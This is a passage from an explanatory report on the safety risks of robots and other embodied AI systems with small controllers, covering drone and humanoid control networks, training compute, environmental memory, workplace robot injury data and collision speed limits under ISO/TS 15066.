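# Safety risks of robots and other embodied AI systems with limited computation

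## What "embodied" and "limited computation" mean

Robot lawnmowers, vacuum cleaners, drones and humanoid robots all sense the physical world and move through it, and any of them can injure a person or damage property. Many run on a few hand-written rules or on a neural network far smaller than the ones behind chatbots. Engineers have long treated injuries from such machines as a matter of product and machine safety, while AI safety researchers have mostly studied large general-purpose models. People disagree about whether ordinary product safety already covers small autonomous machines or whether neither field does, partly because they use the words "embodied" and "limited computation" loosely.

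### The loop inside a robot lawnmower

The owner of a basic robot lawnmower first lays a wire around the edge of the lawn and around anything the mower should avoid. The base station sends a low-voltage current through the wire. The consumer organisation Consumer NZ explains that this current creates an electromagnetic field, which sensors on the mower detect. Stihl's *How The Robotic Mower Works; Operating Principle* describes a mower that follows randomly selected paths inside the wire and detects solid obstacles with an impact sensor. According to Husqvarna's *How do Automower® Robotic Lawn Mowers work?*, the mower stops, reverses and tries another direction after a bump, shuts off its blades if someone lifts it, and returns to the charging station when the battery runs low.

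Take a single bump against a garden chair. The impact sensor sends a signal to a small processor, which applies the rule for bumps and sends new commands to the wheel motors. The mower backs away and turns. It now stands in a different place, with a strip of shorter grass behind it, and its sensors take their next readings from there. Nothing in this sequence requires a map of the garden or any recognition of the chair; the same rule serves for a tree or a forgotten toy. (Husqvarna also sells models that navigate by satellite, and it describes sensors that slow the mower before contact, so the bump-and-turn account fits only the simpler machines.)

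The mower is an embodied agent, a system that senses the physical world, acts on it, and senses the results in a continuous loop. Its controller is the set of rules that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Other machines use a neural network instead of rules, and some use both.

Safety engineers also use three other words more strictly than most people do. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the spinning blade. Harm is the injury or damage, such as a cut foot. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The blade remains a hazard as long as the mower can cut grass, but the lift sensor lowers the risk because a person who picks up the mower is less likely to touch a moving blade.

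### How wide the word "embodied" should be

"Embodied" has no settled definition, as Roy, Posner and colleagues acknowledge in *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (2021). They call an intelligence embodied when it purposefully exchanges both energy and information with a physical environment, which may be simulated if the simulation enforces physical constraints. The exchange of energy matters for safety because a system that puts energy into its surroundings can have lasting effects on them. Roy and colleagues also point out that exploring some parts of the world carries an extremely high penalty, often unknown to the agent.

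Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, define embodied AI more narrowly, as the overlap between classical robots and agentic AI, meaning software with some autonomy and capacity for reasoning. Their definition excludes many industrial machines. They also concede that the term is partly a marketing device for setting recent products apart from traditional robotics.

Under the narrow definition, a bump-and-turn mower hardly counts as embodied AI. That is reasonable for writing about robots that follow spoken instructions, but less useful for studying injuries, since a blade cuts the same way whatever software controls it. The broad definition includes the mower and even a thermostat, which reads a room's temperature, switches the heating and then reads the temperature it has helped to produce. It excludes a chatbot that only returns text. Roy and colleagues can still count a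 robot that exists only in a simulator as embodied, but it matters little to a study of injuries because it cannot hurt anyone.

### Simple controllers and complicated behaviour

The idea that a simple controller can produce complicated behaviour is much older than current AI. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, described an ant that leaves a winding track as it walks across a beach. He argued that the track is complicated mostly because the beach is. The ant turns aside for each obstacle it meets, and an observer who saw only the track would think the ant far more complex than it is.

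Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist, had already built machines of this kind in the late 1940s. His "tortoises" were small wheeled robots, each with a light sensor, a touch sensor and two vacuum tubes to control it, and they steered towards lights and worked their way around obstacles. *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition* (Hoffmann and Pfeifer, 2018) links Walter's work to that of the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, who designed a series of imaginary two-wheeled vehicles in the 1980s. In the simplest of these, the sensors connect directly to the motors. If a vehicle has two light sensors and each speeds up the wheel on its own side, a lamp on the left makes the left wheel run faster, and the vehicle turns away from the lamp. If each sensor is wired to the opposite wheel instead, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and accelerates as it gets closer.

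The roboticist Rodney Brooks applied the observation to building robots. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he argued that explicit internal models get in the way of simple intelligence, and that it is better "to use the world as its own model". His robots ran several layers of control in parallel, each connecting sensors to motors in a fairly simple way.

Hoffmann and Pfeifer note that Braitenberg's mechanisms are simple and fully deterministic, but the noise of the real world makes their behaviour hard to predict. Even a short list of rules may therefore produce behaviour that surprises the person who wrote it. They also note that purely reactive machines cannot learn from experience or predict what comes next. A purely reactive mower can respond to a child who has touched it, but it cannot anticipate one who is running towards it.

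### Three meanings of limited computation

"Limited computation" can refer to a controller's training compute, its number of parameters, or its on-machine processing, and a system can be small by one of these measures and large by another. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. Parameters are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. On-machine processing is the arithmetic that the robot's own electronics must perform, often hundreds of times a second, to keep it moving.

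Small drones can fly with very little computation. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) built a flight controller with 2,084 parameters and flew it on ten different quadrotors weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms. They first trained 1,000 "teacher" networks, each for one simulated drone, and then trained a single small network to imitate them all. The teachers were about 55 times larger than the final controller. All the training ran on one consumer laptop, taking about 34 hours for the teachers and another two for the imitation. If the laptop sustained a trillion operations a second, training took roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP. The finished network needs less than a tenth of the processing power available on even the most limited drones in the test.

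Other groups have used less computation by some measure. *Learning to Fly in Seconds* (2023) describes a controller for a real quadrotor that took 18 seconds to train on a laptop. In *HyperPPO* (2023), a network with one layer of four neurons steered a palm-sized drone that had a 168 MHz processor, although training the network took 500 million simulated steps. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025), a paper on a widely used open-source autopilot, reports a network with layers of 64 and 32 neurons and about 3,200 parameters. The network fits in 50 kilobytes of memory and computes a command in 93 microseconds.

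These figures cover only the controller. In the PX4 experiment, an external motion-capture system measured the drone's position and sent it to the aircraft. A drone that had to find its own position from camera images would need considerably more computation.

Humanoid robots need larger networks, but the computation needed to train them varies enormously. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) trained walking controllers on a single consumer graphics processor (GPU) and also ran controllers from the same method on real robots. *XMimic and XSoma* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) cut the training time for walking on rough ground to 46 seconds on four data-centre GPUs, though so far only in simulation. Training *SONIC* (2025), a controller that reproduces a wide range of human movements, took 128 GPUs a week, or about 21,000 GPU-hours, and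 its developers tried networks of 1.2 to 42 million parameters. *SuperMimic* (2026) beat the released SONIC controller's tracking score after three hours of training on one GPU.

Training took at most about 10¹⁷ FLOP for the 15-minute walker and about 10²² for SONIC. These upper bounds assume the chips ran at peak speed throughout, and they include the computation for simulating physics. SONIC and SuperMimic differ by a factor of more than a thousand in GPU-hours, so training compute is a poor guide to what a humanoid's controller can do.

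Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a company announcement, describes a balance controller in commercial development. The network has 10 million parameters and issues 1,000 commands a second, which implies about 20 billion operations a second. Figure also states that it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. That older code would have had no training compute or learned parameters, but it was still complex, so low computation by these measures does not imply low complexity.

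Robot foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that turn images and instructions into robot actions. One example is Helix, an earlier system from the company Figure. Curiosity's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, a secondary summary, lists a vision-language part with about 7 billion parameters and a faster part with 80 million that produces the movements. The trade publication New Equipment Digest's *Helix* repeats the company's claim that the system runs entirely on low-power GPUs inside the robot. The research institute Epoch AI puts Helix's training at 8.8 × 10²² FLOP, which includes the earlier training of any model whose parameters affect the robot's actions but excludes simulation.

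Even models like Helix are small compared with frontier models. In mid-2025 Epoch AI found that the largest models for robotic manipulation typically used about 1% of the training compute of frontier models in other fields, and suggested that scarce robot data and hardware constraints might explain the gap. Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) gives another reason, which is that small vision-language models already suffice for tasks such as parsing a spoken command. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is Grok 4, a language model from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Since frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, the leading models of late 2026 probably used more.

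| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Learned parameters | Processing while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a fixed rule | None | None | One comparison per reading |
| Basic robot vacuum, bump-and-turn type | None | None | A few hand-written rules on a small chip |
| Small learned flight controller (Eschmann and colleagues) | About 10¹⁷, estimated from laptop time | 2,084 | Under 10% of a small drone's processor |
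| Humanoid walking and balance controllers | At most about 10¹⁷ (Seo and colleagues) to 10²² (*SONIC*), estimated from GPU time | 10 million (Figure); 1.2 to 42 million (*SONIC*) | About 20 billion operations a second (Figure) |
| Robot foundation model (Helix) | 8.8 × 10²² (Epoch AI) | About 7 billion (Curiosity) | Low-power GPUs on the robot (New Equipment Digest) |
| Frontier language model (Grok 4) | About 5 × 10²⁶ (Epoch AI) | Typically hundreds of billions or more | Data centre |

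Grok 4 took several billion times more compute to train than the flight controller. A low-compute system has a controller that took far less computation to build than the thresholds in frontier AI laws, and that can run on the machine itself. The thermostat, the vacuum, the flight controller and the humanoid controllers all clearly qualify. Helix also qualifies, on Epoch AI's estimate, though it is a big model by most ordinary standards. A robot that sends its camera images to a frontier model in a data centre does not qualify, even if its onboard chip is modest.

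### Action safety and decision safety

Action safety concerns the physics of a movement, such as whether the machine hits someone, exceeds a safe force or drives a joint past its limit. Decision safety concerns whether the action was right for that place and moment. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. The arm may have stayed within every limit on speed and force, but the glass still falls and breaks.

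The software in Figure's robot is divided in a roughly similar way. One network interprets the scene and sets goals, and another turns those goals into joint positions. The balance controller then carries out the motion, but it doesn't correct a bad goal, however well it keeps the robot balanced.

Simple machines also raise questions of decision safety, but people answer most of them in advance. The mower's designer chose a single response to every obstacle, and its owner decided where the wire runs and when the machine works. Its controller has no step that assesses whether it is safe to start mowing, even if a toddler is asleep on the lawn. Industrial robots traditionally relied on similar advance decisions. According to the Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*, safety standards assumed that engineers could map a robotic arm's path and then limit the risk with a cage or a laser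 tripwire. A robot that uses a foundation model to work out how to clean up a spill plans on the spot, so its designers can settle much less beforehand.

The boundary between the two kinds of safety is not sharp. A push that is harmless to a healthy adult may knock over a frail one, so even setting a force limit requires judging who is likely to be nearby.

Functional safety is the engineering discipline of making a machine's safety functions, the parts meant to prevent injury, work reliably when components or software fail. For the mower, engineers would check whether the blades still stop if the lift sensor breaks.

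A frontier AI safety framework is a law or company policy for managing severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models, such as the risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons. Several of these laws impose duties on a developer only if training its model took more than a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. A drone controller trained on a laptop is far below that threshold.

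## How a machine can do much with little computation

A network as small as Eschmann and colleagues' flight controller can keep a drone in the air because it has to solve only a small part of the problem. A machine's surroundings may store information it would otherwise have to remember, and its body may move usefully without detailed commands. Most of the computation can also happen beforehand, during training in simulation, so a small network is enough once the machine is running.

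### Surroundings that serve as memory

A boundary wire marks the edge of a lawn, so a basic robotic mower does not have to store the lawn's shape. The mower's owner lays that wire, but some machines leave marks themselves and act on them later. In 1959 the biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word "stigmergy" for this kind of coordination in termites, which respond to the state of the nest rather than to instructions from one another. Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Radhika Nagpal (2014) applied the principle in TERMES, a system of small climbing robots that build with bricks. A person specifies the finished structure, and software works out a one-way route across it. Each robot carries a brick along this route, compares the height of the spot ahead with the heights around it, and sets the brick down if a short list of rules permits. The rules prevent gaps that a robot cannot fill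 and steps that it cannot climb.

TERMES robots exchange no messages, and none keeps a record of what the others have laid, because the height of the structure already contains that information. One robot working alone can run the same program. It still needs the route in its memory and must keep track of its place on it, so the bricks replace only part of what a central planner would store. The researchers also did the hardest reasoning in advance, when they worked out rules that would always lead to the finished structure. (Other groups have managed with even less, and have gathered robots into a cluster using one one-bit sensor on each.)

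*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of memory held outside the machine. Its setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The paper defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees something about the past. Let O_t be what the agent observes at time t. An observation o is an artifact of a different observation o′ if, whenever O_t = o, there was some earlier time t′ at which O_t′ = o′. In the paper's example, a reader folds the corner of a page before putting a book down, and the folded corner guarantees that the reader saw the page unfolded earlier.

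Their main result, the Artifact Reduction Theorem, shows that an agent with artifacts needs less of its history. It uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Let H be a history of m observations that includes at least one artifact. The theorem states that there is a shorter history H′, with m − 1 observations, such that

I(O_t+1; H) = I(O_t+1; H′).

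In words, the shorter history predicts the next observation just as well as the full one. To prove it, Martin and colleagues delete from H the earlier observation that the artifact reveals. The information in H then equals the information in H′ plus whatever the deleted observation would add to H′:

I(O_t+1; H) = I(O_t+1; H′) + I(O_t+1; O_t′ | H′).

The artifact is still in H′ and determines the deleted observation, so the last term is zero. If several artifacts each reveal a different observation, the history can shrink by one observation per artifact.

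The proof assumes slightly more than the definition provides, namely that the artifact establishes when the earlier observation happened. A folded corner on its own shows only that the page was once flat, not when. If the timing affects what comes next, deleting the earlier observation could lose information.

Martin and colleagues also tested whether artifacts save memory in practice. They trained agents in a simulated 13-by-13 grid. Each cell had a faint pattern of black and white pixels, and an agent could see at most its own cell and the eight around it. The agent could move in four directions. When it reached a goal that it could not see, it earned a reward of 1 and returned to the start. In one version, the floor had only the background patterns. In others, the researchers drew the shortest path to the goal or let the agent leave a trail that gradually faded.

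The simplest agents were linear learners, which score each possible move by multiplying every visible pixel by a learned weight and adding up the results. An agent earned a reward of 1 each time it reached the goal, so its total reward is the number of times it did so. The table gives averages over 30 training runs.

| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path drawn on the floor | Fading trail left by the agent |
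|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

When the shortest path was visible, learners with 16 weights per action did about as well as learners with 400 weights and no path. Judging by the paper's totals, 256 weights was the smallest size tested at which linear learners regularly reached the goal without a path. Smaller ones sometimes reached it too, although the paper's text states that they could not.

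This is good evidence that a marked environment can make up for a small controller, but weaker evidence that the environment acted as memory. The researchers drew the shortest path themselves, which gave the agent the answer to the task, so the path was more like a row of signposts than a record of the agent's past. The fading trail is a fairer test of memory, but its benefit passed the paper's statistical test only for learners with 256 weights. With the trail, those learners outperformed 400-weight learners on the unmarked floor. Randomly drawn paths and geometric landmarks also helped some learners, perhaps because they made places easier to tell apart. The number of weights also determined how many pixels the linear learners received. A learner with 16 weights received only a patch of 4 by 4 pixels in the middle of its own cell, so its poor results without a path may be due as much to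 its narrow view as to its small memory.

These experiments used no physical robots, and Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only completely reliable artifacts. Real marks wear away, and other people can move them. If a gardener moves a boundary wire by a metre, the mower's route changes, but an engineer who inspected its software afterwards would find no change.

### Bodies that need less control

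In 1990 Tad McGeer described a two-legged machine that walked down a shallow slope without motors, sensors or electronics. Each leg swings forward like a pendulum while the other carries the weight. Gravity replaces the energy the machine loses when a foot strikes the ground. If the designer chooses the masses, leg lengths and foot shape well, small disturbances die out within a few steps. Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005) described powered successors that walk on level ground with small motors and simple control. One used about as much energy as a walking person, relative to weight and distance.

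Soft grippers simplify control by conforming to an object's shape. Brown, Rodenberg and colleagues (2010) filled a rubber bag with ground coffee and pressed it onto an object, so that the loose grains flowed around it. When a pump drew the air out of the bag, the grains locked together and held the object. A hand with separate fingers needs some estimate of the object's shape to plan where each finger should go, whereas the bag needs only commands to press down and start the pump. The bag will also grip whatever is beneath it, including someone's fingers, because the mechanism has no way to tell objects apart.

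Researchers often call these effects "morphological computation" because they see the body as doing calculations that a processor would otherwise have to do. Miłkowski (2018) argues in *Morphological Computation* that many such bodies do not compute anything. On this account, a computing device works with states that could take different physical forms. A thermostat's threshold, for example, could be a voltage or a level of light in an optical fibre, as long as the receiver responds correctly. A passive walker's physical states can't be swapped in this way because it depends on Earth's gravity pulling on its actual limbs. Calling it a computer also adds nothing to the physical explanation of why it walks.

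Miłkowski makes a related objection to the claim that robots "offload" computation to their bodies. A female cricket's ears respond mainly to sounds between 4 and 5 kilohertz and are highly directional, which helps her find a singing male. A robot with an ordinary microphone would pick up everything from 20 hertz to 20 kilohertz and have to filter out most of it. A robot with cricket-like ears would have far less to filter, so the ears remove the need for that computation rather than moving it to the body.

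Some bodies do compute, as Miłkowski accepts. One robot's mechanics carry out the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Miłkowski doubts that this made the robot more efficient, since electronics work faster than moving parts, and argues that in general, changing the hardware normally alters computing speed only by a constant factor. Theorists ignore constant factors when they study how computing time grows with problem size, but these factors matter to robot designers because a factor of ten may determine whether a controller fits on a small drone's chip.

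The objection is largely about vocabulary. Miłkowski prefers the term "morphological control", which is compatible with the engineering claim that a suitable body makes the controller's problem easier. If Miłkowski is right, counts of computation are even less informative about robots. They can't capture a passive walker's ability to stay upright, because the walker performs no operations.

A body designed to save computation in one setting may do badly in another. A worn foot, a heavier load or a wet floor can change how a machine moves even if its software stays the same.

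### Small networks that race drones

In first-person-view drone racing, pilots steer drones through a series of gates while wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced an autonomous drone called Swift against three human champions on an indoor track with seven gates. Swift won 15 of the 25 races, and its fastest time was half a second better than the best human time.

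Swift uses separate software for perception and control. The perception software combines camera images with readings from motion sensors, and a neural network detects the corners of the gates. The software also has a map of the track, so it can use each gate it detects to correct its estimate of the drone's position, which would otherwise drift.

The control network's input is a list of 31 numbers rather than an image. These numbers describe the drone's position, velocity and orientation, the corners of the next gate, and the previous command. The network outputs four numbers, one for total thrust and three for how fast the drone should rotate about each axis. Conventional flight software then turns these into motor commands.

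The researchers trained this network by reinforcement learning in a simulator. They rewarded it for approaching the next gate, keeping that gate in the camera's view and flying smoothly, and penalised it for crashing. Training ran 100 simulated drones in parallel for a total of 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one desktop workstation.

A controller trained only in simulation often fails on a real machine, because no simulator reproduces the machine exactly. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore flew the real drone for about 50 seconds, measured how its sensors and movements differed from the simulation, and added those differences to the simulator. Training then continued for another 20 million steps. In simulated tests with more realistic aerodynamics or sensor noise, three alternative methods failed to complete a single lap, while Swift's method lost only a little time. Swift had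 the advantage of real flight data in this comparison. The alternatives improved when the researchers gave them the same data on sensor errors, but they still did not finish reliably.

Swift had raced in a laboratory where a motion-capture system had supplied some of its training data. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that did not use one. The team, from Delft University of Technology, entered a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 in which the organisers supplied the drones, set the track and banned external positioning systems. MonoRace beat three human world champions in successive knockout heats, although the official results give no finishing time for either side in the final. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that no AI-controlled drone had previously beaten a human pilot in an international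 racing competition.

| | Swift (Kaufmann and colleagues) | MonoRace (Bahnam and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Control network | Two layers of 128 neurons | Three layers of 64 neurons |
| Parameters, calculated from the layer sizes | About 21,000 | About 10,000 |
| Inputs | 31 numbers | 24 numbers |
| Outputs | Thrust and three rotation rates | Commands for four motors |
| Computer used for vision | Nvidia Jetson TX2 | Nvidia Jetson Orin NX |
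| Training of the control network | 100 million steps in 50 minutes, then 20 million more | In simulation; time not reported |
| Results against human champions | Won 15 of 25 races | Won three knockout heats |

MonoRace's control network runs 500 times a second on the drone's flight controller, which has a 480 MHz processor. Its vision software needs a separate computer with a GPU, so most of the onboard computation goes into working out where the drone is.

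The Delft team also prepared its network for the real world differently. It varied the simulated drone's physical properties during training, often by 40 or 50% in either direction, so that the network learned to fly many variations of the drone. During the fastest real flight, some measured forces fell outside the 30% range used in testing, but the drone still finished the course.

The team trained several networks for the same track and found that faster ones were generally less reliable. The most reliable network completed 88% of 43 flights, and its best time for two laps was about 23 seconds. The fastest network took 16.56 seconds. One early network switched the motors almost constantly between minimum and maximum power, and they overheated. The original objective had not discouraged overheating, and the problem became apparent only from the network's behaviour. The team then added a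 penalty for abrupt changes in the motor commands.

Two other projects from 2025 suggest that these results do not depend on one laboratory's design. *On Your Own* (2025) reports a drone that beat professional pilots in an arena with measuring equipment and was competitive with a champion in an arena without it. *SkyDreamer* (2025) turns camera images into motor commands with a single learned system that runs entirely on the drone. Earlier champion-level racing drones used separate modules. SkyDreamer's developers describe its flying as "likely" champion-level.

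### Walking robots and layered humanoids

Legged robots are harder to simulate than drones, partly because their feet keep making and breaking contact with the ground. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs more than 30 kilograms. The controller was a neural network with two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 neurons.

The main obstacle was the robot's motors, whose response to a command depends on friction, springs and delays that engineers find hard to describe with equations. The researchers recorded how the real motors behaved, trained a second small network to imitate them, and placed it inside the simulator. Training the walking controller then took about four hours on a desktop computer. The controller worked on the real robot without further training and walked faster than earlier controllers had on the same robot. The researchers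 also used this method to train a controller that got the robot back on its feet after a fall.

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) cut training time by simulating thousands of robots at once on a single GPU. A simulated ANYmal learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in about twenty, and the researchers transferred the result to the real robot. Seo and colleagues also simulated many robots in parallel to train their humanoid controllers in 15 minutes.

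A walking controller of this kind follows commands such as "forward at half a metre a second" but does not decide where to go. In a robot that does household tasks, another part of the software must supply the commands, and that part usually needs a much larger network.

Figure runs the large and small networks in its humanoid at different speeds. According to the company's 2025 announcement of Helix, the large vision-language network updates 7 to 9 times a second, turning camera images and a spoken instruction into a compact list of numbers. The smaller network combines the latest list with fresh sensor readings and issues 200 commands a second, without waiting for the large network to finish. The balance controller in Helix 02 runs faster still.

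The arrangement makes a large model usable on a robot that could fall over in less than a second. At the rates Figure gave in 2025, the second layer issues 22 to 29 commands for every update from the vision-language layer, so the robot can adjust its grip or footing many times before the large model processes another image.

Fast lower layers do not guarantee a quick response to every event. Suppose the robot is walking at one metre a second when a child steps in front of it, and only the vision-language layer can recognise the child as a reason to stop. That layer updates seven times a second, so the robot may travel 14 centimetres before the layer begins to process an image of the child. The faster layers could stop the robot sooner, but only if their training had prepared them for such a case.

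### What the size of a controller leaves out

A moving machine's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v is its speed, so it doesn't depend on the size of the network controlling the machine. The MonoRace drone weighed 966 grams and reached 28.2 metres a second, or about 100 kilometres an hour. At that speed it carried about 385 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from nearly four metres. Eschmann and colleagues used one network to fly drones that differed 75-fold in weight. At the same speed, the heaviest would carry 75 times as much energy into a collision as the lightest.

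Training compute is also a poor guide to what a machine can do. Swift's control network needed less than an hour and a half of training in simulation on one workstation, if the later training ran at the same speed as the first 50 minutes. This used far less compute than the thresholds in frontier AI laws, but it was enough for Swift to beat world champions at drone racing.

These figures are low partly because they leave out the vision network, map of the track, accurate simulator and years of earlier research that Swift also needed. That is a good reason not to describe the whole drone as a system of 21,000 parameters. Even with the vision network included, Swift would still be small enough to run on a computer that the drone could carry. A count of FLOP would not include the map or the engineers' knowledge, however much they contributed.

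Computation is a better guide to how many different things a machine can do than to how fast or heavy it is. Figure uses about 7 billion parameters to interpret scenes and instructions, and 10 million to keep its robot balanced. MonoRace's control network can fly a drone through a known course of gates faster than a champion, but it can't do anything else without retraining. A rule based on training compute would therefore be more likely to cover versatile machines than fast or heavy ones.

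### What small controllers still cannot do

Small racing controllers do badly when race conditions differ from those they were trained in. In January 2026 the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi by five heats to four. According to the institute's own account, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), the drone often took an early lead but lost the last heat when it clipped a gate and could not recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, told Dajani that unfamiliar lighting can affect the drone's camera and that air disturbed by a nearby drone can make it lose control.

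Swift had similar weaknesses. Human pilots can keep flying after a crash if the drone still works, but Swift was not trained to recover from one. It also had no information about its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected time, whereas a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to reduce the risk of a crash. Four of its ten losses followed collisions with the other drone and four followed collisions with a gate.

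More training could remove some of these limits without a much larger network. With a small controller, ANYmal learned to get up after a fall, so a racing drone could plausibly learn to recover from some collisions. More varied training images might also make the vision software less sensitive to lighting.

Avoiding other drones is harder, because the controller receives no information about them. In a race between four autonomous drones at the 2025 competition, MonoRace caught up with a slower drone and flew into it. Bahnam and colleagues think the main challenge is detecting and avoiding other drones without adding too much computation. All 24 of the control network's inputs describe either the drone itself or the gates. A person standing on the track would not change any of these inputs unless the person blocked the camera's view of a gate, so further training of that network alone could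 not teach it to steer around people.

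## How robots injure people by contact, and the limits on force and distance

Most of the evidence on robot injuries comes from factories, where robots have been used near people since the 1960s. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", and read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. The search found 41 deaths. In 32, a robot touched the worker while moving under its own power, and 34 involved robots fixed in place. At least 24 happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

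Maintenance is dangerous because workers go inside the fence that otherwise protects them from the robot. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada climbed over it, and the arm crushed him. His colleagues did not know how to switch the robot off.

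Layne thinks 41 is probably an undercount, since a keyword search finds only deaths whose descriptions contain the right words. Researchers at Layne's agency, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), had earlier counted 61 deaths for the shorter period from 1992 to 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. These deaths are hard to count partly because injury records had no standard codes for robots, as NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* explains. Keyword searches can also include deaths that robots didn't cause. Searching for "robot" in *Accident Search Results*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, returns a death in February 2024 in which a robot arm crushed a worker's chest, but also a death from natural causes.

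Nonfatal injuries are far more common than deaths, and most are minor. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, of which 85% involved only medical care or at most a week off work. The other 15% accounted for 91% of the cost. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts for a robot, so "robot-related" does not always mean that a robot hit someone. The number of claims fell by about half over the period, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped. The data do not include how many robots were in use or how long people worked near them, so they cannot be used to calculate the risk per robot. In 55% of cases, it is unclear whether the robot was in a cage.

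In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues examined 77 severe US robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mostly amputated fingers or fractured heads and torsos, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet. The data came from reports that employers must file after an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. OSHA's summary of these reports covers only employers under federal OSHA. Michigan runs its own programme, so its factories are largely missing, even though Michigan and Ohio had the most deaths in Layne's count. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 robot accidents between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

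All of these records cover only people at work, so they leave out injuries at home, such as a robot mower cutting a child's foot. The records also contain almost nothing about the software that controlled the robot, so they cannot show whether robots with more capable controllers hurt fewer people.

### Three machines that did not recognise a person

In January 1979, an automated inventory system at a Ford factory in Michigan was malfunctioning, so Robert Williams, aged 25, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. The arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle hit him from behind and killed him. Layne describes this as the first robot-related death in the United States, and notes that the robot kept working for half an hour before anyone found his body. The machine evidently had no sensor that would stop it when a person was in the way.

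In July 2022 a robot arm at a chess tournament in Moscow broke a seven-year-old boy's finger. The robot had just taken one of his pieces, and he began his reply before the arm had finished moving. It could follow the moves on the board but did not distinguish a finger from a chess piece, and it held on until adults pulled the boy free. A Russian chess official said afterwards that the boy should have waited his turn, so one of the robot's main safety measures was relying on players, including young children, to wait until the arm had finished moving.

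The third machine was an industrial robot that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets at a South Korean packing plant. In November 2023 it killed a robotics company employee who was checking its sensor. The news agency Yonhap reported that the arm gripped the man and pressed him against the conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest. The robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box. A sensor that detects only whether something is present cannot make that distinction.

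### What happens in a collision

Crushing kills more workers than blows do. In Layne's count, 25 workers died after equipment caught or compressed them, and five died after an object or piece of equipment struck them. When a robot hits someone who is free to move, the person's body can recoil, so the contact is short and some of the robot's energy goes into moving the person. If a wall or table holds the person in place, the body absorbs nearly all of that energy by deforming.

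*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives the usual speed limit from a simple model, in which the robot and the body part are two masses connected by a spring of stiffness k, which represents soft tissue. The masses are "effective" masses, meaning how heavy each side feels at the point of contact. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms, but engineers treat it as 2 kilograms because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. They treat a thigh as 75 kilograms, the weight of a whole adult, because a standing person's leg cannot easily move out of the way.

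The standard approximation of a robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts, plus the mass of its payload. Zanella and colleagues report that this is often too cautious. In some arm positions, however, it underestimates the effective mass and so allows too high a speed.

Suppose the robot has effective mass m_R and speed v, and the person has effective mass m_H and is standing still. The spring is most compressed when both masses are moving at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that shared speed is

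v* = m_R v / (m_R + m_H).

The pair has less kinetic energy at that moment than the robot had before contact. The difference is in the spring, and it equals

½μv², where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R.

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force F stores energy F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within a chosen limit:

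v = F / √(μk).

This is the contact-speed limit in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. (The current industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, includes the same limits unchanged.)

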